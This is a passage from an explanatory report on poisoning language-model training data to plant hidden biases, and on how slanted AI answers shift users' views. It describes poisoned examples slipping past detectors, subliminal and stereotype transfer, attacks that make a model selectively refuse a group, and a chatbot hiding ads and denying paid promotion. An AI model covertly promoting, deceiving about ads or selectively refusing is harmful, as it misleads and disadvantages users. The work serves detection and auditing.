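The student's rate rose by up to four more points when it learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to alternative words, instead of from the finished text alone. The teacher and student don't have to come from the same model family, as the targeted rate rose from 55.6% to 74.6% when a Gemma teacher trained a Qwen student.

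### Five detectors that missed the promotion

A developer could screen the contractors' examples before training on them. Chaudhari and colleagues tested five detectors on both poisoned and clean examples.

| Detector | Built to find | Poisoned answers | Clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Garbled or low-quality text | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| Toxicity | Hateful or offensive language | 0% | 0% |
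| Regard | Favourable or unfavourable language about social groups | 32.9% negative, 19.0% positive | 61.4% negative, 3.1% positive |
| HONEST | Hurtful words from lists in several languages | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Autorater | Bias of any kind, scored from 1 to 10 | Low scores | Much the same spread of scores |

A perplexity filter would discard the clean answers first, because they have higher perplexity. But the comparison favours the attack, because the same model, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, wrote the poisoned answers and calculated the perplexity, and a model usually assigns low perplexity to its own text. The gap might be smaller with a different model, but the poisoned answers still wouldn't score as garbled text, because they are fluent English.

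The toxicity result needs little explanation, since an advertisement for a shop contains no insults.

Regard also gave clearly different results for the two sets. Many of the reviews were complaints, and a faithful summary of a complaint sounds negative. The poisoned summaries sounded more cheerful because they ended by recommending somewhere else to shop. A filter that looked for hostile language would therefore remove the faithful summaries. The difference could still help someone who had clean answers to the same reviews for comparison, but a developer who has just bought the data doesn't.

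Despite its name, HONEST is meant to detect when a model completes sentences in a hurtful way, not when it is dishonest. Chaudhari and colleagues nevertheless present the tiny difference as a failure to detect dishonesty.

The autorater, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, had the best chance of catching the poisoned summaries because its instructions covered many kinds of bias. But it gave them about the same scores as clean examples from five other tasks. The test was hard because the researchers had used bias scores from a smaller Qwen model to help prepare the poisoned answers. The autorater also judged each example separately, and a single suggestion to shop elsewhere can look like helpful advice to a customer with cut feet.

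Yan and colleagues' filter checked for quality instead of bias and removed most of the poisoned data. Chaudhari and colleagues don't report trying it. It might have caught some of these examples, because suggestions of other places to shop are irrelevant when a user has requested a summary.

### Rules for each task

The researchers propose a remedy based on the same idea. For each task, the developer lists what an answer must not contain. For instance, a summary of a product review must not suggest alternative products, and code must not use unapproved libraries. An autorater then checks every example against its task's rules, and a person reviews those it flags. The developer doesn't have to guess which brand somebody is promoting, because the rule excludes all of them.

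Chaudhari and colleagues do not test this remedy or measure how much work it would take. Much of the work would be in writing the rules, because a developer would need them for each task it used, and the public collection from which they took their examples contains 1,616 tasks. Reviewing the flagged examples could take less work. If the autorater wrongly flagged 1% of the clean examples in a set of 10,000, a reviewer would have to read about 100 clean examples to find at most 25 poisoned ones. One person could do that in a day, but a set of several million examples would need a large staff.

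The rules also fail where the manipulation matters most, such as when people ask which laptop to buy, because no rule can forbid brands in those answers. The developer could limit how often any one brand appears in them, but this requires counting across the whole dataset, and a dataset that nobody has manipulated might also favour the better laptop. The researchers concede that a determined attacker may get around the rules.

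### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Content rules can't catch training examples that never mention the brand or viewpoint they promote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a preference from such data, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the experiment and repeat it on small open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

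The researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw away any output containing anything except numbers and separators. They trained a student model on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named cats more often than it had before the training.

The usual explanation is that the teacher and student start as copies of the same model. A model uses the same parameters for numbers and for animals, so an instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates. Training the student to match those numbers adjusts its parameters, and some of the adjustments also make "cat" more likely. Earlier research cited by Nief and colleagues supports this explanation, finding that the effect disappeared when training excluded the tokens where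 the teacher and student would have made different choices.

An unrelated student model has different parameters, so the same adjustments may have nothing to do with cats. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) note in *Phantom Transfer* that training a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o had almost no effect in earlier tests.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile even when teacher and student are copies of the same model. They trained students on datasets of 10,000 number lists from a teacher that favoured wolves, then asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. The original seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. Training with the standard system prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen, raised the rate to 50.4%. Training with a prompt telling it that it is ChatGPT raised the rate to 97.9%. Both students reached these rates only when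 the test used the same system prompt as the training. With an empty prompt in the test, they named the wolf in only about 13% of answers.

The training method also mattered. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves computing power by leaving a model's original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. They found no effect for dolphins, and none in Llama 3.1. They conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA and an unreliable way to pass on a bias. However, this conclusion applies only to the open models, because the original study found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works.

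### Stories and code that carry a stereotype

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, tested training material more realistic than random numbers. Developers increasingly train models on stories, code and other text written by models. The researchers weakened a teacher model's safety training, gave it a stereotype to treat as fact and had it write short stories or programs. They then used software to remove every text that mentioned the group concerned, even indirectly. They trained the student models on up to 3,700 of the remaining stories, or on the remaining code.

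The researchers tested the students on BBQ questions that don't contain enough information to answer, such as who probably planted a bomb. The right answer is always "unknown". The score combines the model's preference for the stereotyped answer, $b$, with how often it fails to say "unknown":

$$\text{score}=b\times(1-\text{accuracy})\times 100$$

A model that always answers "unknown" scores zero. With stories, the average score for four stereotypes rose by 25.2 points for Llama 3.1, 19.5 for Mistral and 16.4 for OLMo 2. With code, it rose by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points respectively. These figures overstate the effect somewhat because each was taken when the shift was largest during training. Mathematical problems produced no meaningful change, probably because there is little freedom in how to write a correct solution.

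Cho and colleagues explain the effect with an approximation from earlier research. The probability of an answer $r$ to a request $p$ under a system prompt $s$ is roughly

$$\log P(r\mid p,s)\approx\langle\psi(s),\phi(p,r)\rangle$$

Here $\psi(s)$ and $\phi(p,r)$ are lists of numbers that represent the system prompt and the example. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A story written under a stereotype fits that stereotype very slightly better than other stories, even if it mentions nobody from the group. One such story makes no difference, but thousands all push the student in the same direction.

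The experiment needed a teacher with weakened safety training. When an ordinary teacher received the same stereotypes, its stories made the students slightly less biased. The model also had to lean towards the stereotype already. The share of free-form answers that a GPT-4o judge rated as biased against poor people rose by 61.6 percentage points from a baseline of 18.8%. When the researchers tried to teach the opposite view, that poor people are diligent, the share changed by only 4.6 points. The method is therefore better suited to reinforcing an existing prejudice than to promoting an unknown brand.

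### Do the teacher and student have to be related?

In Cho and colleagues' experiment, average scores still rose much more when the teacher and student models came from the same family. Mistral's score rose by 19.3 points after training on data from a Mistral teacher, but by only 6.6 with data from a Llama teacher. OLMo's rose by 13.5 points with data from its own family and fell by 2.7 with Llama's. The effect therefore required a shared family for OLMo but not for Mistral. The study also used LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' doubts may apply here too.

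Draganov and colleagues report that a preference for a person, country or religion passed from a Gemma teacher to GPT-4.1, OLMo, Llama and Qwen students through short answers to everyday requests, even after filters had removed references to the target. For Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, success rates ranged from 6% to 96%, depending on the student and the target, compared with zero after training on clean data. None of the defences they applied to the data reliably stopped the transfer.

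However, their main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples. When they mixed in clean ones, success depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples. A contractor who writes 25 examples in 10,000 would probably achieve nothing this way. A company that supplies a whole dataset, or supplies a model whose answers others use for training, has a much better chance of succeeding.

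### Testing a dataset for a suspected bias

Cho and colleagues also offer a way to screen such data. The developer first names a suspected bias, then measures how much more likely each text becomes when a model receives that bias as its system prompt:

$$w_i=\log P(r_i\mid p_i,s_{\text{bias}})-\log P(r_i\mid p_i)$$

A high average for the whole dataset suggests that the author wrote it under that bias. Almost any extra sentence changes the probabilities, so the method also calculates averages for 20 harmless sentences of the same form, about topics such as volcanoes or glaciers. It flags the dataset if the average for the suspected bias is more than three standard deviations above the mean for the harmless sentences.

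This flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It found all six datasets about Muslims but only one of the six about men as leaders. The datasets about men as leaders had also shifted the students less in most cases. Because only 12 neutral datasets were tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 22%.

The method detects bias that a filter misses because it adds up thousands of tiny differences. But the developer must already suspect the right bias and know which model wrote the data. When the researchers ran the test with a model from another family, the test raised false alarms on neutral datasets.

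### Bias through selective refusal

A model can also disadvantage a group by declining to help it. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) describe an attack that causes this, which they call Subversive Alignment Injection. The poisoned examples show the model politely refusing ordinary requests that involve a chosen group or topic. The attacker can use them to train a LoRA add-on and publish it on a site such as Hugging Face, where other developers download add-ons for their own products.

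The researchers built a medical chatbot called ChatDoctor on a poisoned model and asked it 100 health questions. With 1% of the training data poisoned, it refused 23% of the questions when the patient was South Asian and hardly any of the same questions when the patient was from another ethnic group. The bias persisted after they trained the poisoned model on 10,000 doctor-patient conversations.

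In a second test, a model summarised each résumé and then judged the applicant from the summary. The researchers had trained the model to refuse to summarise the résumés of Stanford graduates. A refusal lists no qualifications, so the applicant looks unsuitable. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the system rejected 27% of suitable Stanford graduates but only 2% of applicants from other universities with otherwise identical résumés.

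An output filter checks for harmful content, and a refusal contains none. Safety training also produces refusals, so an unnecessary one looks like excessive caution. This resemblance to ordinary refusals also makes the poisoned examples hard to find in the training data. One standard defence discards the examples that are hardest for a model to learn. When the researchers discarded half of the examples this way, they removed only 48% of the poisoned ones, which is no better than chance. They suggest that a safety-tuned model can already refuse requests, so it learns these examples easily. PEFTGuard, a detector that inspects the add-on, classified all ten of their poisoned add-ons as clean, although it recognised add-ons poisoned for other purposes.

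A patient would notice a refusal, but wouldn't know that the chatbot had answered the same question for somebody else. In the hiring system, perhaps nobody reads the summaries. But an employer that stores them could search for refusals and count them by university, which is much easier than judging whether a thousand polite summaries are slightly unfair.

### Model size and real cases

Most of these results come from small models. Chaudhari and colleagues used models with two to 14 billion parameters, and Al Mamun and colleagues mainly used ones with seven to 13 billion. Cho and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only the stereotype about Muslims shifted it strongly. The tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 show that commercial models can also be vulnerable, although all three are now old.

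Larger size may not by itself protect a model from this kind of training data. Yan and colleagues found that negative answers on a topic rose about as much in a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca as in the smaller one. Draganov and colleagues found that more of their targets gained favour in the largest of three Gemma models than in the other two.

In all six studies the researchers planted the bias themselves, so the results show what poisoned data can do but don't measure how often anyone has used it. The Pravda network may be a real attempt, since TildeOpen's developers considered its sites enough of a problem to remove them from their training data. But its articles are raw web text, not instruction examples, and their removal doesn't show that they had biased any model.

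A real case would also be hard to prove. A developer that found 25 slanted summaries could trace them to their author only if it had recorded who wrote each example. Someone who later distils a student model from the poisoned one has even less to investigate, because the contractor's examples aren't in the student's training data.

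## What biased answers do to the people who read them

A biased model does harm only if people act on its answers or come to share its slant. Tang, Sun and colleagues studied how people reacted to a chatbot they had built to work advertisements into its replies (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024). Tang and Shin described the experiment for general readers in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026).

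The software identified the topic of each request, profiled the user from the conversation and picked one of ten suitable products at random to imitate an advertising auction. It then instructed the model to work that product into the answer. For example, someone who wanted a diet and exercise plan got one that suggested a particular calorie-tracking app.

Each of the 179 participants used an ordinary chatbot, one with hidden advertisements, or one that added a small "Sponsored" link to every answer containing an advertisement. Each version ran on both GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5, which made six groups of about 30 people. The researchers told participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants then spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals, drafting cover letters and asking whatever they liked.

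Depending on the group, 67% to 88% of participants who received advertisements noticed products or brands in the chatbot's answers, but many didn't recognise them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed that the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. That was a sensible guess, since an ordinary chatbot names brands for similar reasons. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references.

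GPT-4o with hidden advertisements got the highest ratings of all six groups for credibility, helpfulness, convincingness and relevance, ahead of the same model without advertisements. With groups this small, some of the difference may be chance. There is also little sign that the advertisements improved the answers. When GPT-4o scored a smaller model's replies to a standard set of test conversations, it gave the version with advertisements lower marks in every category. With advertisements, the smaller model's accuracy fell by two to three percentage points on general knowledge and programming, and changed by less than one point on four other tests.

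About half of the participants in the labelled groups didn't notice the "Sponsored" link, and only three or four clicked on it. Even so, participants rated GPT-4o lower on every scale with the label than without it, trusted it less, and were less inclined to take its suggestions. A company that wants its advertisements to work therefore has a reason to make the label faint. About 18 participants questioned the chatbot about the advertising, and many asked it to stop. One complained that it had denied being paid to advertise.

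Tang and Shin write that the chatbot "influenced people's choices about products", which is more than the experiment measured. Participants rated answers and described their own reactions, but nobody bought anything. Twenty-one people said they would use the chatbot's suggestions in real life, but that count includes people who saw no advertisements. The study of reworded prompts is better evidence because its 845 participants said which brand they would pick, although they didn't spend money either.

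The advertising was also heavier than subtle manipulation needs to be. The chatbot promoted a product whenever one was even remotely relevant, nearly eight times per conversation on average. A manipulator who changed one recommendation in twenty would influence fewer people but give each of them much less to notice.

### The advertising that companies label

Assistant makers have since introduced more open advertising. Tang and Shin recount that Microsoft started in 2023 with Bing Chat, now called Copilot. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose which ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) gives Perplexity, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus as further examples.

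OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. They appear below the answer, visually separate and labelled as sponsored, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. OpenAI chooses them based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads. It promised not to show any in conversations about health or politics. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads had reached 89 countries, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026).

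OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it repeated that promise for the picture advertisements described in RTTNews' *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026). Under that promise, buying an advertisement should not change a company's target rate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that letting advertisers pay for a better position in the recommendations would be "catastrophic".

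If OpenAI keeps that promise, the Michigan results don't apply to ChatGPT. In the experiment, the label marked an answer that the advertiser had changed. Somebody who overlooks the label in ChatGPT might mistake an advertisement for a suggestion, but the answer above it is the one they would have received anyway. The experiment shows what could happen if a company moved advertisements into the answers, which Tang and Shin call "just a step away".

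AI companies have a considerable financial incentive to bias answers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by September, and that OpenAI is looking for "more native ways" for businesses to interact with customers in the chatbot. OpenAI has also begun testing agents sponsored by businesses. Some users already believe they have seen paid recommendations in ChatGPT's answers, though no single answer could prove it.

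Tang and Shin advise users to look for the labels that US rules require, be suspicious of little-known brands and watch for sudden changes of tone. These checks might expose a clumsy advertisement for an obscure product, but they would not help with the laptop in the opening example, because a secret manipulator adds no label, brand A is well known and the tone stays the same.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

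*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment on whether slanted AI text changes opinions. In it, 1,506 people in the United States each wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. In the other two groups, GPT-3 suggested how the text might continue whenever the writer paused, and the writer could accept the suggestion word by word. The suggestions praised social media in one of these groups and criticised it in the other.

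Participants were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue the assistant's side in their sentences. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unassisted group. The researchers express such differences as an effect size, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers:

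$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{assisted}}-\bar{x}_{\text{unassisted}}}{s}$$

It was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, which by the usual convention is small.

Independent raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. Yet only 10% of participants who already agreed with that side, and 30% of those who disagreed, said the suggestions were unbalanced. If most people overlook a slant that strong, they have little chance of noticing a shift of a few percentage points.

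Participants earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, so some may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. The fastest writers did move furthest towards the assistant's side in their texts. But people who spent four to six minutes also moved, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves. A more serious weakness is that the researchers didn't ask for opinions before the task.

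The same group, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, corrected this in a follow-up published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in all. In the second, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The control group's opinions did not shift, but people who received slanted suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards the position those suggestions favoured. Most said the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

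In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Suggestions from an AI assistant in favour of testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with the control group. Opinions moved less in another group, which had no assistant but read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. Reading a list is closer to reading a chatbot's answer, so the figures for assisted writing probably overstate the effect of a single slanted answer.

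Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that suggestions can influence people who ignore them. About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none, and their opinions were also closer to the assistant's. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because people who rejected every suggestion may already have differed from the others.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments can't identify the cause. People may adjust their opinions to match what they just wrote, or infer from their own text what they believe. The one-sided arguments may also be easier to remember. Only the last explanation applies equally to someone who reads an answer and writes nothing.

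### Political answers and a city budget

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary conversations with a chatbot. They gave each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to lean liberal, lean conservative or stay neutral. Like the 54 students in the earlier test of one-sided documents, participants asked their own questions. They exchanged about five messages with the model on average.

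The first task covered little-known issues, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. The researchers measured opinions before and after the conversation and compared the shifts under each biased model with those under the neutral model. On issues that liberals usually support, the conservative model multiplied the odds of a more conservative shift by about four for both Democrats ($e^{1.44}\approx4.2$) and Republicans ($e^{1.42}\approx4.1$).

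Five of the eight comparisons showed a significant effect. Republicans who discussed a conservative cause with the conservative model had little room to move further. On liberal causes, the neutral baseline model moved members of both parties to the left, and the liberal model moved them no further. A model can therefore influence people even when nobody has told it to take a side.

In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four public services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then submitted a final version. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose model leaned the opposite way from their party.

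| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

In both groups, roughly 8% of the money moved to a different service. The change in Republicans' funding for veterans could be due to chance, but the other changes are clear. These changes are measured from each person's first budget, so they include any effect that talking to even a neutral chatbot would have had. A separate comparison with the neutral model still found significant differences in most cases.

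Almost half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, which makes people easier to influence in this task than in one where they only look up facts. The money was also imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose by going along with the chatbot.

Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 classify the persuasion techniques in the conversations and found no significant difference between the biased and neutral models, but the subject matter differed. The conservative model talked more about safety and what the country owes its veterans, and the liberal one more about fairness and support for vulnerable residents. A mayor could reasonably consider all of these, so a filter that looked for manipulative language would find about as much of it in the neutral model's answers as in the biased models' answers.

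### Warnings, labels and knowledge of AI

In that study, 54% of the people who used a biased model correctly said afterwards that it was biased. The model had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others, so noticing the bias did not seem to protect them. The researchers caution that the groups were small and that people who notice bias may differ in other ways from people who don't.

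Explicit warnings did no better in the follow-up on assisted writing. Williams-Ceci's team told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. The failure of the later warning is especially worrying because a company or newspaper that uncovers a manipulation can usually warn people only after they have read the answers.

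In open persuasion, unlike in a subtly biased answer, readers can see that the text is arguing for something. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment with messages about four policies, including geoengineering and salaries for college athletes. Some messages were labeled as written by an AI, some as written by a human, and some had no label. The AI label didn't make the messages less persuasive. Readers can learn from such a label who wrote an argument but not whether it is one-sided, and they may not care who wrote an argument they find convincing.

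However, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that such warnings reduce how much of an AI system's bias people pick up. In its first experiment, one group learned how often an AI system made errors, a second learned how often it was right, and a third learned nothing about its accuracy. An error rate makes sense only for tasks with right and wrong answers. This kind of warning may therefore help because people have both a reason to check and something to check against. But a shopper who hears that an assistant may favour certain laptops doesn't know which ones, and a wrong guess could put them off a brand that deserved its recommendation.

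Fisher and colleagues recommend teaching people about AI because participants who claimed to know more about it than average were less affected. The evidence for this is thin, with one clear result, for Democrats discussing conservative causes, and two marginal ones. The researchers describe adding knowledge as a separate factor for all participants, so the result seems to mean that knowledgeable Democrats moved further left whichever model they used, which isn't the same as resisting a model's bias.

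### Ten million shopping questions

A small effect on each person can add up when many people use the same assistant. As an illustration, suppose an assistant answers ten million shopping questions a month and someone raises a brand's target rate from 20% to 25%:

$$10{,}000{,}000\times(0.25-0.20)=500{,}000$$

If users ask ten million such questions a month, the brand gets half a million extra recommendations. Ten million is a reasonable assumption because ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to RTTNews, so fewer than one in a hundred would need to ask one such question a month.

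Search Engine Journal reports an early price of about $60 per thousand views for ChatGPT's labelled advertisements. At that price, half a million views cost about $30,000. The manipulator gets half a million mentions inside the answers, where they look like the assistant's own judgement.

But a recommendation is not a sale. The number of choices that change also depends on $f$, the difference that a recommendation makes to the probability that a person picks the brand:

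$$\text{changed choices}=\text{questions}\times\text{shift}\times f$$

Nobody has measured $f$ for real purchases made on an assistant's advice. The table uses two invented values and two rough ones from experiments.

| Value of $f$ | Where it comes from | Changed choices per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Invented: nearly everyone ignores the advice or buys nothing | 5,000 |
| 10% | Invented: one person in ten follows it | 50,000 |
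| 33% | People judging pictures of faces | About 165,000 |
| 70% | Imaginary television shoppers | About 350,000 |

The 33% comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI system's answer. When it differed from theirs, they changed their minds about a third of the time. Shoppers might be harder to sway, because choosing a different laptop could cost them hundreds of dollars, while changing an answer about faces costs nothing. But the participants had already committed to an answer, and many shoppers ask an assistant before they have one, which might make them easier to sway.

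The 70% comes from the study of reworded prompts. The share of people who would pick the target television rose about 70% as much as the share who noticed it as a recommendation. For games consoles, the figure was only about 25%. This difference is a good reason not to apply one value to a whole market.

Shoppers who look elsewhere before buying would lower $f$. In the Michigan experiment, 120 of the 179 participants tended to trust the chatbot and only four mentioned checking its answers, though people probably take more care with an expensive purchase. Checking works only if the other source is independent, since a second assistant that retrieves the same planted web page will confirm the first one's recommendation.

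All the experiments measured opinions or choices within minutes of the exposure, and none shows whether the effect lasts for weeks. This matters less for shopping than for politics, because a person may buy a laptop the same afternoon, while a change of opinion has to last until election day to affect a vote. Evidence from older media suggests that repeated exposure can have lasting effects. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 led 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. But viewers could watch the channel every day, while the conversations in these experiments were short and happened once.

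The models in these experiments, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, are also old. In the Michigan study, GPT-4o influenced people more than GPT-3.5 did and was better at making advertisements fit the answer. If that trend has continued, current assistants may influence people more than the models in these experiments did.

Competing manipulators could partly cancel each other out. Suppose five laptop brands each appear in 20% of the answers, with one brand per answer, and two of them manipulate their share up to 25%. Neither gains on the other, but the three brands that did nothing fall to an average of 16.7%, each losing an average of about 333,000 recommendations a month. Opposing political campaigns might likewise leave average opinion unchanged while individual readers still get slanted answers. When a company biases its own assistant, there is no competitor inside the assistant to offset the bias.

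## Finding a bias by comparing many answers

A person or program reading answers one at a time couldn't tell Brand A's half a million extra recommendations a month from the millions of similar answers.

### Why one answer isn't enough

A detector reads an answer and either flags it or lets it pass. Its hit rate is the share of a manipulated assistant's answers that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of an unmanipulated assistant's answers that it flags. Suppose the manipulation raises the share of answers naming brand A from 20% to 25% and changes nothing else. Answers that name brand A then read the same from either assistant, and so do all the others. If the detector flags a share $a$ of the answers that name brand A and a share $b$ of the rest, then

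$$\text{hit rate}=0.25a+0.75b,\qquad \text{false-alarm rate}=0.20a+0.80b$$

$$\text{hit rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}=0.05\,(a-b)\le 0.05$$

The gap is largest when the detector flags every answer that names brand A and doesn't flag any other answer. It then flags 25% of the manipulated assistant's answers and 20% of the unmanipulated assistant's. A more capable detector can't widen the gap, because $a$ can't exceed 1 and $b$ can't fall below 0.

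These five points are the total variation distance between the two assistants, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of answers. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies the same limit to software that tries to recognise AI-written essays, and traces it to *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). The limit holds for any two sources of text, including two assistants.

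A manipulation that also changes the wording is easier to catch. The safety policy written for the Ghostwriter attack had a hit rate 79 points above its false-alarm rate, so the distance in that case must have been at least that large. Screening training examples one at a time has the same limit when each example could plausibly be honest. BiasDef avoids this limit by comparing each retrieved passage with the other search results.

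A single answer is also weak evidence of manipulation. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody has manipulated the assistant, and then reads an answer that names brand A. A manipulated assistant is 1.25 times as likely to give that answer, so the odds of manipulation rise from 1:99 to 1.25:99, a probability of about 1.25%. An answer that names a different brand would instead lower the probability from 1% to about 0.94%. Even if somebody has manipulated the assistant, the auditor would typically have to read about 620 answers before manipulation seemed as likely as not.

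### How many answers it takes

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) proves that with $N$ answers, the gap between hits and false alarms can be at most $N$ times the distance. The proof covers any test based on answers alone, including simple rules and language models used as judges. Ten laptop answers could therefore give a gap of at most 50 points. Real tests do much worse because the number of times brand A is mentioned also varies by chance. The number of answers needed for a reliable result grows with the inverse square of the distance, so detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many answers. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) similarly finds that ratings and rankings by language models are easier to tell from human ones in groups than one at a time.

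The distance is an average over the questions in the test. If one question in a hundred is about laptops, the average falls from 5 points to 0.05, and only about ten of 1,000 answers could reveal the bias. If no question is about laptops, the distance is zero, and collecting more answers won't reveal it.

For questions on the right subject, a standard formula gives the number of answers needed from each of the two systems:

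$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

Here $p_0$ is the baseline rate and $p_1$ the manipulated rate. The auditor chooses $\alpha$, the risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and $\beta$, the risk of missing a real shift. The values of $z$ come from the normal distribution. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real shift, they are 1.96 and 0.84. For the laptop example, the formula gives

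$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.16+0.1875)}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}090$$

| Baseline and manipulated rate | Possible targets tested | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 1 | 20 |
| 20% and 30% | 1 | 290 |
| 20% and 25% | 1 | 1,090 |
| 20% and 21% | 1 | 25,600 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,000 | 3,330 |

The formula assumes that each answer either names the target or doesn't, that the answers are independent, and that the rates stay constant during the test. It is only approximate for groups as small as 20. An auditor who already knows the baseline precisely, perhaps from long records, needs about half as many answers and only from the suspect system.

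Both groups of answers must come from the same questions, because an ordinary paraphrase can move a brand's rate by more than five points. Collecting both groups at the same time and on the same equipment is also safest. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that different graphics processors or ways of batching requests can noticeably change a model's output even if nobody has changed the model.

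The last row of the table is for an auditor who doesn't know the target. Testing 1,000 possible targets at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms on an honest assistant. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.005% for each. That raises the first $z$ from 1.96 to 4.06 and roughly triples the number of answers per group. If each target needs its own questions, as deodorants and political parties do, the search takes 1,000 × 2 × 3,330 answers, or about 6.7 million. Targets that compete in the same answers can share them, so about 6,700 answers to laptop questions would be enough to test every laptop brand.

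A test with too few answers usually finds nothing, and a company could present that result as proof of fairness. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) makes this point about probes, small classifiers used to detect signs of bias in a model's internal activity. Below a certain sample size, they do no better than chance "by necessity, not because models there are unbiased". An audit that reports no bias should also report the smallest shift it could have found.

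### Asking the same question twice with one change

An auditor can often find a bias with fewer answers by asking pairs of questions that are identical except for one detail, such as an applicant's name or a line in the system prompt. The auditor counts only the pairs whose answers differ, because pairs whose answers agree give no information about the effect of that detail.

Suppose a model screens 1,000 résumés, each in two versions. It accepts 250 applicants in the first version and 200 in the second. In 900 pairs, it makes the same decision both times. In 75, it accepts only the first version, and in 25 only the second. If the detail made no difference, these 100 disagreements should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is:

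$$z=\frac{75-25}{\sqrt{75+25}}=5$$

Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a million tests. If the auditor ignored the pairing and compared 25% with 20%, chance would produce a difference this large about once in 135 tests. Pairing helps here because a strong applicant gets accepted in both versions and a weak one in neither, so comparing the two versions of each résumé removes most of the variation between résumés. Pairing wouldn't help someone who asked for "a good laptop" repeatedly, because the answers would vary at random as much within pairs as between them.

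Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for details worth changing. They tested seven models on three yes-or-no tasks: inviting applicants to interview, approving loans and admitting students to a university. For each task, a language model read 30 sample applications, but not the tested models' answers, and suggested details that might sway a decision. For every suggested detail, other models then wrote two versions of each application and rejected those that differed in anything but that detail. This check removed 42% of the suggestions.

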